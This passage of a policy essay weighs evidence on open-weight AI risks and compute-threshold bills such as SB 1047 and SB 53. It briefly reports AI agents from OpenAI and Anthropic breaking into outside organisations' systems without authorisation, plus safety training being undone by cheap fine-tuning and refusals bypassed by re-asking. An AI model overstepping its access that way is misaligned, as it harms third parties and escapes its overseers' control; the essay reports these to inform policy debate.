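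It is hard to see how a model like that would do a billion dollars of damage, although Ladish did not withdraw the forecast. His main reason for opposing open release, he told Filan, was that if companies keep publishing more powerful models, somebody may eventually use one to build a system that can improve itself. He complained that policy papers on open weights tend to leave this out because misuse is easier to discuss. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, the researchers he mentored urged Meta to reconsider publishing the weights of its powerful models at all.

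### Misuse that came to light

When Meta released Llama 2, Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023) reported that government experts worried about people re-engineering free models to develop biological weapons. Meta made users accept a policy on permitted uses, but Axios expected the policy to be hard to enforce.

Narayanan and Kapoor, whose warning about licensing Howard cites, had doubted such fears since the first leak. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, they pointed out that slightly weaker models had been free to download for years, and said they knew of no malicious use outside a research study. They thought that producing text was never the hard part of fraud or propaganda, and that a spammer's main difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for the scam. If there were still no reports of malicious use after the next few months, they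 said, that should make people rethink the risk.

The reported misuse was much smaller than the predicted wave. GNET (2023), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, reported in June that users of the forum 4chan had turned the leaked LLaMA into chatbots that produced hateful material. Meta asked for the download link to be removed, but altered copies of the model kept circulating. LLaMA was not essential, since some users made similar chatbots with other AI tools.

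Closed models had also helped criminals. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who were alarmed by the leak, acknowledged in a letter to Meta that people had used ChatGPT for malware, phishing and financial fraud. As quoted in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, published by Hawley's office, they made the narrower complaint that LLaMA would write a begging letter that pretended to be from someone's son, while ChatGPT refused. They also complained that OpenAI could correct its model after an abuse and Meta could not.

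That last difference also affects the evidence, because OpenAI can look at how customers use its models and close their accounts, while Meta can't see what people do with a downloaded copy. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* reports that Meta didn't reply when a reporter asked how it enforced its terms, and that the reporter found no public case of enforcement. Meta's own safety tests don't provide the missing evidence either. Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* complained that there was no sign the company had tested the model's usefulness for biological weapons with its safeguards removed, although anybody could remove them.

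How much the lack of reports proves depends on the kind of harm. Let *d* be the chance that, if a harm happened, someone would notice it and trace it to the model. If nobody reports such a harm, then

odds that it happened = earlier odds × (1 − *d*).

Police would investigate a mass killing thoroughly, so *d* might be 0.95, and a lack of reports would cut the odds that a model had been used in one to a twentieth of what they were. The victim of a phishing email cannot tell which model wrote it. If *d* is 0.05 for this kind of fraud, a lack of reports lowers the odds by only a twentieth. So it is reasonable to believe that no one has used an open-weight model to kill thousands of people, but nobody knows how much fraud Llama 2 made possible.

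### Novices in a laboratory

There is also experimental evidence on biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Participants received only instruction in safety rules and four hours of training on how to use AI. They had to work out for themselves how to do a set of tasks resembling making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease.

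The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which four of the 77 with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), and its members generally got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

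So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Ladish had suggested to Filan that language models, perhaps with other tools, might multiply the number of people capable of bioterrorism by ten. The results are still hard to reconcile with an effect that large, at least for novices using the models of 2025.

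The trial did not include any open-weight models, but its results still apply to Llama 2 because every model tested was far more capable. If those models, with their filters off, gave beginners only modest help, Llama 2 cannot have given much more, so fear of novice bioterrorists was a poor reason for a limit at Llama 2's level.

Trained biologists may get more out of AI than beginners, who often can't tell when its advice is wrong or what to ask next. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, found that models now beat PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and newer models may be more useful to novices too.

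### How far open models lag

The models that companies keep closed show roughly what anyone will soon be able to download. *Open-weight models*, from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, reported in May 2026 that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, the gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had found a gap of three months and 7 points.

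| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Closed | No estimate | 147.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Open | No estimate | 151.6 |
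| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Closed | No estimate | 158.2 |

Participants in the biology trial could use o3 throughout and GPT-5 in the last two weeks. By April 2026 anyone could download a model that scored slightly higher than either, although the margins of error overlap. If general scores are a fair guide to usefulness in biology, which nobody has shown, the trial's result is mildly reassuring about the open models of early 2026 as well.

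The table also supports MIRI's argument for lowering compute limits over time. Kimi K2.5 took about a quarter as much compute to train as GPT-4 and scores 22 points higher. Its training compute was below PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, so that limit alone would not have covered it, even though it is far better than GPT-4, the model the limit was meant to cap.

Four months may be too short an estimate of the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would make Epoch's four months closer to eight. But private testers often rent open models from outside companies, and if those companies run the models badly, the gap looks bigger than it is. The lag also varies by skill, and Epoch found one of about seven months on a test of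 reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture. The lag has probably shrunk since 2023, because *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, directly measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a test on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

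Safeguards barely hindered the testers. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, sometimes refused a task, they asked again. A full attempt on the network cost only about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

AISI's networks had no defenders who would notice an intruder, so these results don't show that the models could break into a well-guarded company. AISI also warned that open models might not match the most recent jumps by closed ones on the same schedule. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, so AISI's warning may have been right. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive work.

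### What the laboratories' own agents did

In the most alarming incidents of 2026, closed models broke into outside systems without their developers' authorisation. OpenAI reported in August that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

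These cases are good reason to worry about frontier models, especially about whether developers can control their agents, but they are poor evidence for a limit near Llama 2. A rule starting at 10²³ FLOP would have covered the agents' models, and so would one that started much higher and didn't restrict hobbyists. MIRI could fairly reply that its halt would have prevented the incidents.

The events that followed these releases also don't show that open models are safer. A company that discovers its agents inside someone else's network can shut them down, but nobody could do that if people were running an equally capable open model on thousands of private machines. For this reason, AISI calls the risk from releasing such a model irreversible. Its measurements suggest that open models could reach the level of today's closed ones within a year.

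### "No catastrophe followed, so the limits were absurd"

Many accelerationists find this inference obvious, but a good outcome doesn't prove that a precaution was foolish. Suppose each open-weight model above the limits had an independent chance *q* of leading to a catastrophe. The chance that *n* such models lead to none is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If 50 models each carried a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be only 8 per cent, so the absence of one so far is strong evidence against a risk that high. If each carried a 1 per cent risk, the chance would be 61 per cent, and the absence of a catastrophe would be expected. Most people would still find a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe per release far too high.

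The risks aren't really independent, because the same few attackers would choose among all the models. In the interview, Ladish asked whether the world has seen so little bioterrorism because it is extremely difficult or because hardly anyone has tried. If hardly anyone has tried, a few years without an attack are little evidence of what an attacker could do with AI. *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that AI will make bioterrorism slightly more effective before making it vastly more effective, so small attacks would serve as a warning. But it concedes that attempts are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there might be no attempt between those two stages.

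The absence of a catastrophe also fits what some supporters of the limits predicted. Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy said in 2023 that the models then available probably could not cause one.

The case that the limits were too low is stronger when it compares the benefits they would have blocked with the harms they would have prevented. They would have made it difficult or impossible to publish models that people used for ordinary work and for safety research. AISI, which takes the risks seriously, lists private hosting, adaptation to special tasks and independence from suppliers among the benefits of open-weight models, and some of its own safety work depends on such models. The limits would have prevented some hateful chatbots and an unknown amount of fraud, much of which criminals could have committed anyway. A limit at Llama 2's level therefore looks like a mistake for the models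 of 2023, though that is little evidence of where a limit should be now.

### "The limits were for later models, so the absence of harm proves nothing"

This is a fair defence of Larsen and MIRI, because none of their reasons for low limits implies that Llama 2 itself would do any harm.

But Ladish's forecast and the warning about "loads" of phishing both predicted it. People who oppose a particular release because of the damage it will do can't later say they were only worried about its successors.

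Even on Larsen's and MIRI's views, harmless releases are evidence about where the danger begins. A regulator in 2023 might have thought it begins somewhere between 10²³ and 10²⁸ FLOP and given each of the five tenfold ranges a 20 per cent chance. If models in the lowest range then proved harmless, the other four ranges would each have a 25 per cent chance, and the regulator would have a reason to raise the limit. Better algorithms would be a reason to lower it again. At the threefold yearly improvement MIRI assumes, three years of progress would lower the danger point by a factor of 27.

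Kimi K2.5, released in 2026, took nearly 60 times the Center for AI Safety's example limit of 10²³ FLOP to train, and its makers had much better algorithms than anyone had in 2023. If it has done no serious harm, that is evidence that a limit of 10²³ FLOP was premature in 2023 by a wide margin. The evidence would be stronger after several more years, because someone may still find a harmful use for the model and no one can recall it.

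Larsen's worry that someone would build a dangerous system on top of a published model has become a weaker reason to have stopped Llama 2 in particular. The leading open models in Epoch's and AISI's comparisons are Chinese, and their developers decide whether to publish them. An American licensing requirement for Llama 2 would not have applied to those developers, though a treaty that included China might.

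### Have the optimists forecast any better?

Accelerationists made fewer testable predictions. Howard's argument for giving everyone access allows for some damage from open models. It also concerns extremely powerful AI, so a few quiet years with weaker models don't confirm it.

From the New World's *The Case For Open Source* went further, claiming that public scrutiny makes security problems in software far easier to fix and that open-source AI "benefits everyone". Researchers have learned things from open weights that they couldn't have learned otherwise. But finding a flaw in a published model does not repair the copies people have already downloaded, and open-source AI did not benefit the people targeted by the 4chan chatbots.

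The 2026 incidents are more damaging to Marc Andreessen's premise that people control AI because they own it. His argument needed ownership to guarantee control, but OpenAI and Anthropic owned their models and still did not keep them within bounds. Neither incident shows that an AI wants to kill anyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor have the best record of predictions so far, though they are not accelerationists and took no position on whether companies should publish their models. They expected less malicious use than most experts did, explained why, and said what would change their minds. Their prediction was about spam and disinformation, where the writing is easy even without AI, so it does not apply to hacking. Ladish told Filan that in hacking "knowledge is everything", and he was much more confident that AI would become dangerous in hacking than in biology.

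The next few years should test that. *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and predicts billions of dollars in damage. Whether defenders keep up, as Howard hopes, depends partly on how quickly they can install security fixes. Ladish expected Google and Apple to manage this, because they already update their products automatically, but expected makers of cheap internet-connected devices to fall behind.

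## Two bills of 2024 and the charge that they were extreme

Two American bills of 2024 spelled out what would happen when a developer crossed a compute limit. In April the Center for AI Policy published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act as model legislation for Congress, though no member had agreed to sponsor it. In California, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, had introduced SB 1047 in February, and both houses of the legislature passed it that summer. Neil Chilson attacked the two together in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, but their requirements were very different.

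### Four tiers and four permits

The Center's Act would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an administrator appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants frontier AI regulated and supported most of the bill, goes through it section by section and quotes the clauses that caused the most trouble.

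The bill sorted AI systems into tiers by level of concern. A system trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP began as "low-concern", and its developer had no duties. Above that threshold, it was "medium-concern", and the developer had to register a training plan beforehand that specified who was training the system, where, for what purpose and with how much compute. The developer then had to test the system every month. If it reached 80 per cent on any listed benchmark, it became "high-concern", and the developer had to stop training and report. That tier also included any system with a capability that could pose a major security risk, or with capabilities near the frontier.

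The medium tier would have filled up quickly. Nine days after the Center published its draft, Meta released Llama 3, which it had trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The version with 70 billion parameters took

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

six times the limit. The 8-billion-parameter version, at 7.2 × 10²³, fell just below it. A clause exempting existing systems might have spared both, depending on when Congress passed the bill, but not their successors.

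For a high-concern system, a developer would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment. The developer would have to apply again after a substantial change to the model or its users. A panel of three randomly chosen officials, called "AI Judges", would decide each application within 60 days if the agency had enough staff. A developer who applied for the four permits one after another could wait 240 days.

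The panels would score applications, and the bill listed the factors they should consider but set no passing score. Some factors were specific, such as a plan to stop thieves stealing the weights. Another was the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. Mowshowitz, a sympathetic reader of the bill, thought this could be a prelude to refusing Elon Musk a permit, or to locking out newcomers generally. Howard saw the same danger in licensing.

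The top tier was for "extremely high-concern" systems, which the agency would have a year to define. The agency would consider whether the developer had a mathematical proof that the system was robustly aligned when it set the rules for deploying them. Nobody can produce such a proof for a large language model, so in practice this tier would have been a ban until somebody found a way.

The penalties were also severe. Developers would face strict liability for harm, with an exception for honest error, and victims could sue them directly. Publishing a model as open source was explicitly no defence. Anyone who trained a system after the agency refused a permit, or who defied an emergency order, could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit was a lesser crime, with a sentence of six months to a year. 1a3orn's word "criminalize", a loose description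 of the 2023 proposals, is literally accurate for this bill.

### Weather models

Chilson wrote that the agency would govern "a wide range of AI systems, from weather forecasting to weapons". Jason Green-Lowe, who had become the Center's executive director, replied on 8 July in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (Green-Lowe, 2024) that the bill "explicitly exempts" benign systems such as weather models.

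The bill listed weather forecasting among the uses that qualified for a fast track, along with self-driving cars, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. A developer on the fast track would fill in a form of less than two pages and pay no fee. That is a much lighter duty than Chilson implied, but developers would still have to file the form.

In practice most weather models would not have needed even the form. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, is one of the best known, and training it took about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips. If each chip ran at its full speed of 2.75 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total would be

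32 × (2.75 × 10¹⁴) × (2.4 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 2 × 10²² FLOP,

about a fiftieth of the amount at which the medium tier began. So Green-Lowe was right about the effect and wrong about the reason. Chilson's example gave readers a false idea of whom the bill would trouble.

### Open-source developers

Chilson said that open-source projects would "somehow" have to verify and track the identities of all their users and make sure each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false. He wrote that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly so as not to disadvantage them.

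Chilson left out that a project below the high-concern tier needed no permit. For projects at or above that tier, he was closer to the truth than the Center's reply suggests. When deciding on a permit for model weights, officials would consider whether the developer knew its customers' real identities and limited access to people who held permits themselves. For deployment, they would consider plans to trace the system's use, monitor it, shut it down and prevent dangerous modifications. These were factors in a score, so failing one did not automatically mean rejection, but a developer who puts weights on a public website would fail nearly all of them.

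The bill's drafters saw the problem. They told officials to weigh the benefits of "voluntary, collaborative, and transparent development" against the risk that nobody could withdraw an open model that turned out to be dangerous, and they forbade automatic refusals. Mowshowitz found this incoherent. He concluded that an open-weight model would "utterly fail" five of the eight considerations for deployment, so anyone who took the rest of the bill seriously would have to treat a high-concern open-weight model as illegal. He approved of that result, which makes his reading more persuasive than Chilson's on this point.

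A fee waiver doesn't help a developer who cannot get the permit. Because the bill required a permit to possess weights, people who downloaded a high-concern model might have needed permits too. Green-Lowe could have defended this openly by saying that such models are too dangerous to publish. Instead, he presented the bill as fair to open source, and he never addressed Chilson's point about tracking users of covered models in his letter.

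### Emergency powers

The two men also disagreed about how long the administrator could act alone. Chilson wrote that the administrator could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months without asking anyone. Green-Lowe said the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved. They can't both be right, and Mowshowitz's account doesn't show who is, because it describes only what the president could do.

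The president's powers went beyond either figure. The president could declare an emergency lasting up to a year, and only a longer one would need Congress. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize weights, limit access to hardware, impose a general moratorium, or take any other lawful action that the administrator thought necessary against an imminent major security risk. So even if Green-Lowe was right about the two months, that limit applied only to the administrator acting alone, and a shutdown backed by the president could last six times as long.

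Mowshowitz disliked emergency powers but asked what critics would prefer a president to do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat. He thought a president would act with or without a statute. This is a good reason to have some emergency power, but a weaker reason for a year-long moratorium on an industry, since a government could order a halt to a single dangerous system. According to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a narrower federal bill of July 2026 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a particular model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a final one.

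### Easier to tighten than to loosen

Chilson's complaints about how the agency would make its rules attracted less attention than his example of weather models, but they are stronger. He described a "one-way ratchet", under which the administrator could easily tighten rules but relax them only with difficulty.

The text supports his claim. If the agency tightened a definition or a scoring rule, a court could not weaken the change without "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would pose no major security risk, unless the agency had exceeded its authority. A company would thus have to prove the absence of a danger that experts cannot agree how to measure. Courts would apply no such test to a rule that loosened the limits. The yearly review of the thresholds also favored tighter limits, since it covered whether they were adequate and not whether they were still necessary.

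Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can strike down an agency's rule, and the agency may not then reissue one that is "substantially the same". The bill also treated a new rule as different enough if it changed one material threshold or consequence by at least 20 per cent. If Congress struck down a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the agency could set a stricter one of 8 × 10²³, and Congress would have to vote again to block it. Mowshowitz called for removing this provision. Chilson overstated the bill's effect when he said it tried to exempt the administrator from the Act. The bill let urgent rules take effect without the usual delay, but Congress could still disapprove them afterwards.

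A commenter on the same post, *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, did not object to the aim but counted at least 50 measures that had never been tried in federal law. The commenter compared trying them all at once to inventing a recipe without ever having written one, and argued that the result would be a mess and the cook wouldn't know which ingredient was to blame.

Some of the other attacks were careless. Matt Mittelsteadt, another policy analyst, objected to a clause about what courts should do if they found part of the law unconstitutional. He said it amounted to a claim that AI was too scary to follow the constitution. Under the clause, judges were to amend a defective provision so that it reduced risk "to the maximum extent permitted by the Constitution", which is nearly the opposite. Having judges rewrite a statute is odd, since American courts usually strike out the bad part and leave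 the rest, but it doesn't defy the Constitution. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the whole bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". That depends on whether training and publishing a model counts as speech, which American courts had not settled.

Green-Lowe's letter called the bill "commonsense" and its rules "narrowly targeted". The Center for AI Policy was franker about the version it wrote a year later, which it described as "relatively ambitious" compared with anything Congress was discussing, and as roughly the minimum needed for a reasonable chance of survival. Both descriptions fit the 2024 bill better than "commonsense" does. The bill would have let an agency refuse permits because of an applicant's reputation, with prison for those who went ahead anyway, which is strict by any ordinary standard. Whether it was too strict depends on the size of the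 risk, as it does for a halt.

The idea of needing government permission to release a model has since become less outlandish. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the federal government's request, and the Trump administration then gave the company a "green light" for the full launch in July 2026. But that arrangement covered only one company and one model, and it included none of the scores, judges or felony penalties proposed in 2024.

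### What SB 1047 asked for

Wiener's bill let a developer train and release a very large model without a state permit, provided that it took precautions and wrote them down. The April 2024 text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), was one of many versions, and much of the argument came from people criticising one version and defending another.

In its final form, the bill applied to a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and at a cost of at least $100 million. Before training such a model, the developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack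 on infrastructure. The developer also had to publish the plan with trade secrets removed, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Cloud companies would also have to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

Wiener changed the bill several times. The most important amendments came in August 2024, partly in response to suggestions from Anthropic.

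| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | In April, 10²⁶ operations or similar performance | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million |
| Fine-tuned versions that count as new models | 3 × 10²⁵ operations | 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The attorney general, with a board in an existing agency |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
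| Yearly statement of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury |
| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |

Chilson wrote his article before the August amendments. He accepted that the bill's language was milder than that of the Center's Act but thought the effect could be similarly authoritarian. He said developers would have to prove in advance that their product could "never" be used to cause critical damage, and that a regulator that disliked a research proposal could block it entirely. Neither claim was accurate even before the amendments. The bill required only reasonable assurance, and developers would submit certifications to the Frontier Model Division without needing its approval for their projects.

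He counted more than 30 uses of "reasonable" in the bill and dismissed it as a weasel word that officials could define as they pleased. The word is vague, but judges and juries have been deciding what counts as reasonable care for well over a century, in cases about everything from cars to surgery, and they would have made the final decision under this bill too. The main difficulty for developers would have been that no court had yet decided what reasonable care looks like for a frontier model.

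### Prison, start-ups and existing models

Some venture capitalists said that the bill could send founders to prison. The claim had a basis in an intermediate version from the California Legislature, which required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify each year under penalty of perjury that the company was complying. Perjury in California can lead to up to four years in prison. But it means wilfully stating something that one knows or believes to be false, so neither an executive who made an honest mistake about a model's dangers nor a programmer who never signed the form would have committed a crime. After the bill changed in August, even an executive who lied would have faced only civil penalties.

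Those penalties could still be large. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could seek up to 10 per cent of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, on top of damages.

The claim that the bill covered start-ups was more accurate in April than in August. As algorithms improve, a small company can match the performance of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations while using much less compute, so the early test of "similar performance" would eventually have covered such companies. The later cost condition prevented this. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, a training run gets 40 per cent of that, and an hour on the chip costs $2. Then 10²⁶ operations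 take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. If the price of computing halved, the same run would cost $70 million and the bill would no longer cover it. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the state could later update the compute threshold but never the monetary ones.

A start-up that spends $100 million on training one model can afford a safety plan. The more serious worry was that the law would make larger companies stop publishing their models, which would hurt the thousands of small firms that build products on them.

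As for existing models, the final bill caught none that anyone had publicly identified. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a fifth of the threshold. The largest open-weight model of the time was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 after training it on 15.6 trillion tokens. It took

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

less than two-fifths of the threshold. The charge that fits several proposals of 2023, including the Center for AI Policy's, doesn't fit SB 1047.

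### Would it have ended open release?

The shutdown requirement alarmed open-source developers most, because they could not switch off copies of a model on other people's computers. Wiener responded by limiting the requirement to models the developer still controlled. Meta, for example, would have had no duty to shut down other people's copies of a model it had published.

The duty of care was harder to avoid. A developer had to consider what others might do with altered versions of its model. It remained responsible for those versions unless someone fine-tuned the model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million, which made that person the developer of a new model. Ladish and his colleagues had removed the safeguards from Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. A company with a covered model that could help someone kill thousands of people would therefore have struggled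 to argue that publishing the weights was reasonable, even if it had trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

So the bill would still have allowed open release of every open-weight model then available, and of larger models too weak to cause a disaster. It might have made open release impossible for models above the threshold that could cause one. Supporters of the bill would say that was its purpose. Someone who shares Howard's view that wide access is the best defence will object to that result, and no change to the thresholds would satisfy them.

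Some much later open models would also have stayed below the threshold. Training Kimi K2.5, released in 2026, took about a seventeenth of the threshold compute.

### Critics who accepted regulation

Many of the bill's opponents had no connection to effective accelerationism. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team and the teaching company Coursera, wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. He compared a model to an electric motor, which could go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and argued that it makes no sense to hold the motor's maker responsible for the bomb. He also thought the bill's vague requirements would frighten developers into publishing less, even if no court ever punished them.

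The comparison works for most of what people do with a language model, and is a good argument against making developers pay for every phishing email. It works less well for the harms the bill named. A motor adds little to a bomber's abilities, because motors are everywhere and the explosive is the hard part. The bill covered disasters that a model materially enabled, and excluded harm from information that people could easily get elsewhere. If a model ever supplied the hard part of making a weapon, a law against using weapons would come too late, and the person who used it would be unlikely to have $500 million to pay for the damage. Ng's point about fear is stronger, since it doesn't depend on how a court would read the text. A cautious legal department might have told a company not to publish a model that the law allowed.

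Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener in August with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models. They supported efforts to make AI safer but feared that the bill would burden open-source work and leave a few large companies in control of AI. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, worried about the bill's effect on universities, which rarely have the money to train large models and depend on those that companies release. She too had a stake in the industry, as the founder of an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

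Zoe Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress urged the governor to veto the bill. Lofgren thought it concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected harms already happening, such as disinformation and sexual deepfakes. Researchers like Timnit Gebru make the same complaint about safety advocates generally. The complaint is a reason to pass other laws as well, but it does not show that this one required too much.

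These critics were mostly predicting how companies would behave, so the bill's text can't refute them the way it refutes the claim about prison. They and safety advocates disagreed less about what the bill said than about how Meta's lawyers would read it.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

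His main objection was that the bill picked out models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so a law that covered only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill held large models to strict standards even for basic tasks, and took no account of whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI systems behave and could change with the technology.

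An accelerationist could agree with parts of Newsom's reasoning, especially the warning that the bill might hold back innovation. But his main objection was that the bill regulated too little in one respect, while Andreessen and Chilson thought it regulated too much. A law that followed his reasoning and covered small but dangerous models would apply to the start-ups and open-source developers whom the bill's opponents said they were protecting.

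Later models are evidence that he was right on the facts. The bill would not have covered Kimi K2.5 or, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right, even GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025. MIRI would conclude that the threshold was much too high.

This is still a strange reason for having no law. A law that covers some dangerous models gives more protection than no law, and the legislature could have extended it later. Newsom's complaint about basic tasks is also weak, because the bill's safety duties concerned only critical harms. A company whose model did basic tasks would have had to check that it couldn't help with a biological weapon, but the bill didn't restrict the basic tasks themselves. Opponents had lobbied Newsom hard, and he may have had political reasons that he left out of his message, but nobody has shown that they decided the veto.

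He asked Li and other academics for advice on what to do next. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took no position on any particular bill and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. By then legislators were already writing narrower bills, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes their emphasis on transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047.

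## Narrower laws of 2025 and 2026 and the opposition to them

Newsom signed one of the narrower bills, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. New York and Illinois adopted similar laws, and two members of Congress drafted a federal version. If people opposed SB 1047 because it required too much, most of them would be expected to drop their opposition to bills that required far less, while people who objected to any rule would be expected to continue.

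### What the three laws require

SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, and they may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger.

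Wiener left out the parts of SB 1047 that had caused the most trouble: the duty to take reasonable care, the shutdown requirement, the yearly audit and the identity checks by cloud companies. A company may publish any model's weights. It decides how much safety is enough, and must then follow the safety document it has published. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, approves of this light regulation. But his *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) points out that a company can comply with a document that has almost no content, and gives Elon Musk's xAI as an example.

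New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53.

Illinois restored the yearly audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Most of the law's duties start in January 2028. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), New York requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify.

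| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as signed | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | 10²⁶ operations, $100 million training cost | 10²⁶ operations, $500 million revenue | 10²⁶ operations, $500 million revenue | 10²⁶ operations, $500 million revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No |
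| Outside audit | Yearly | None | One | Yearly |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
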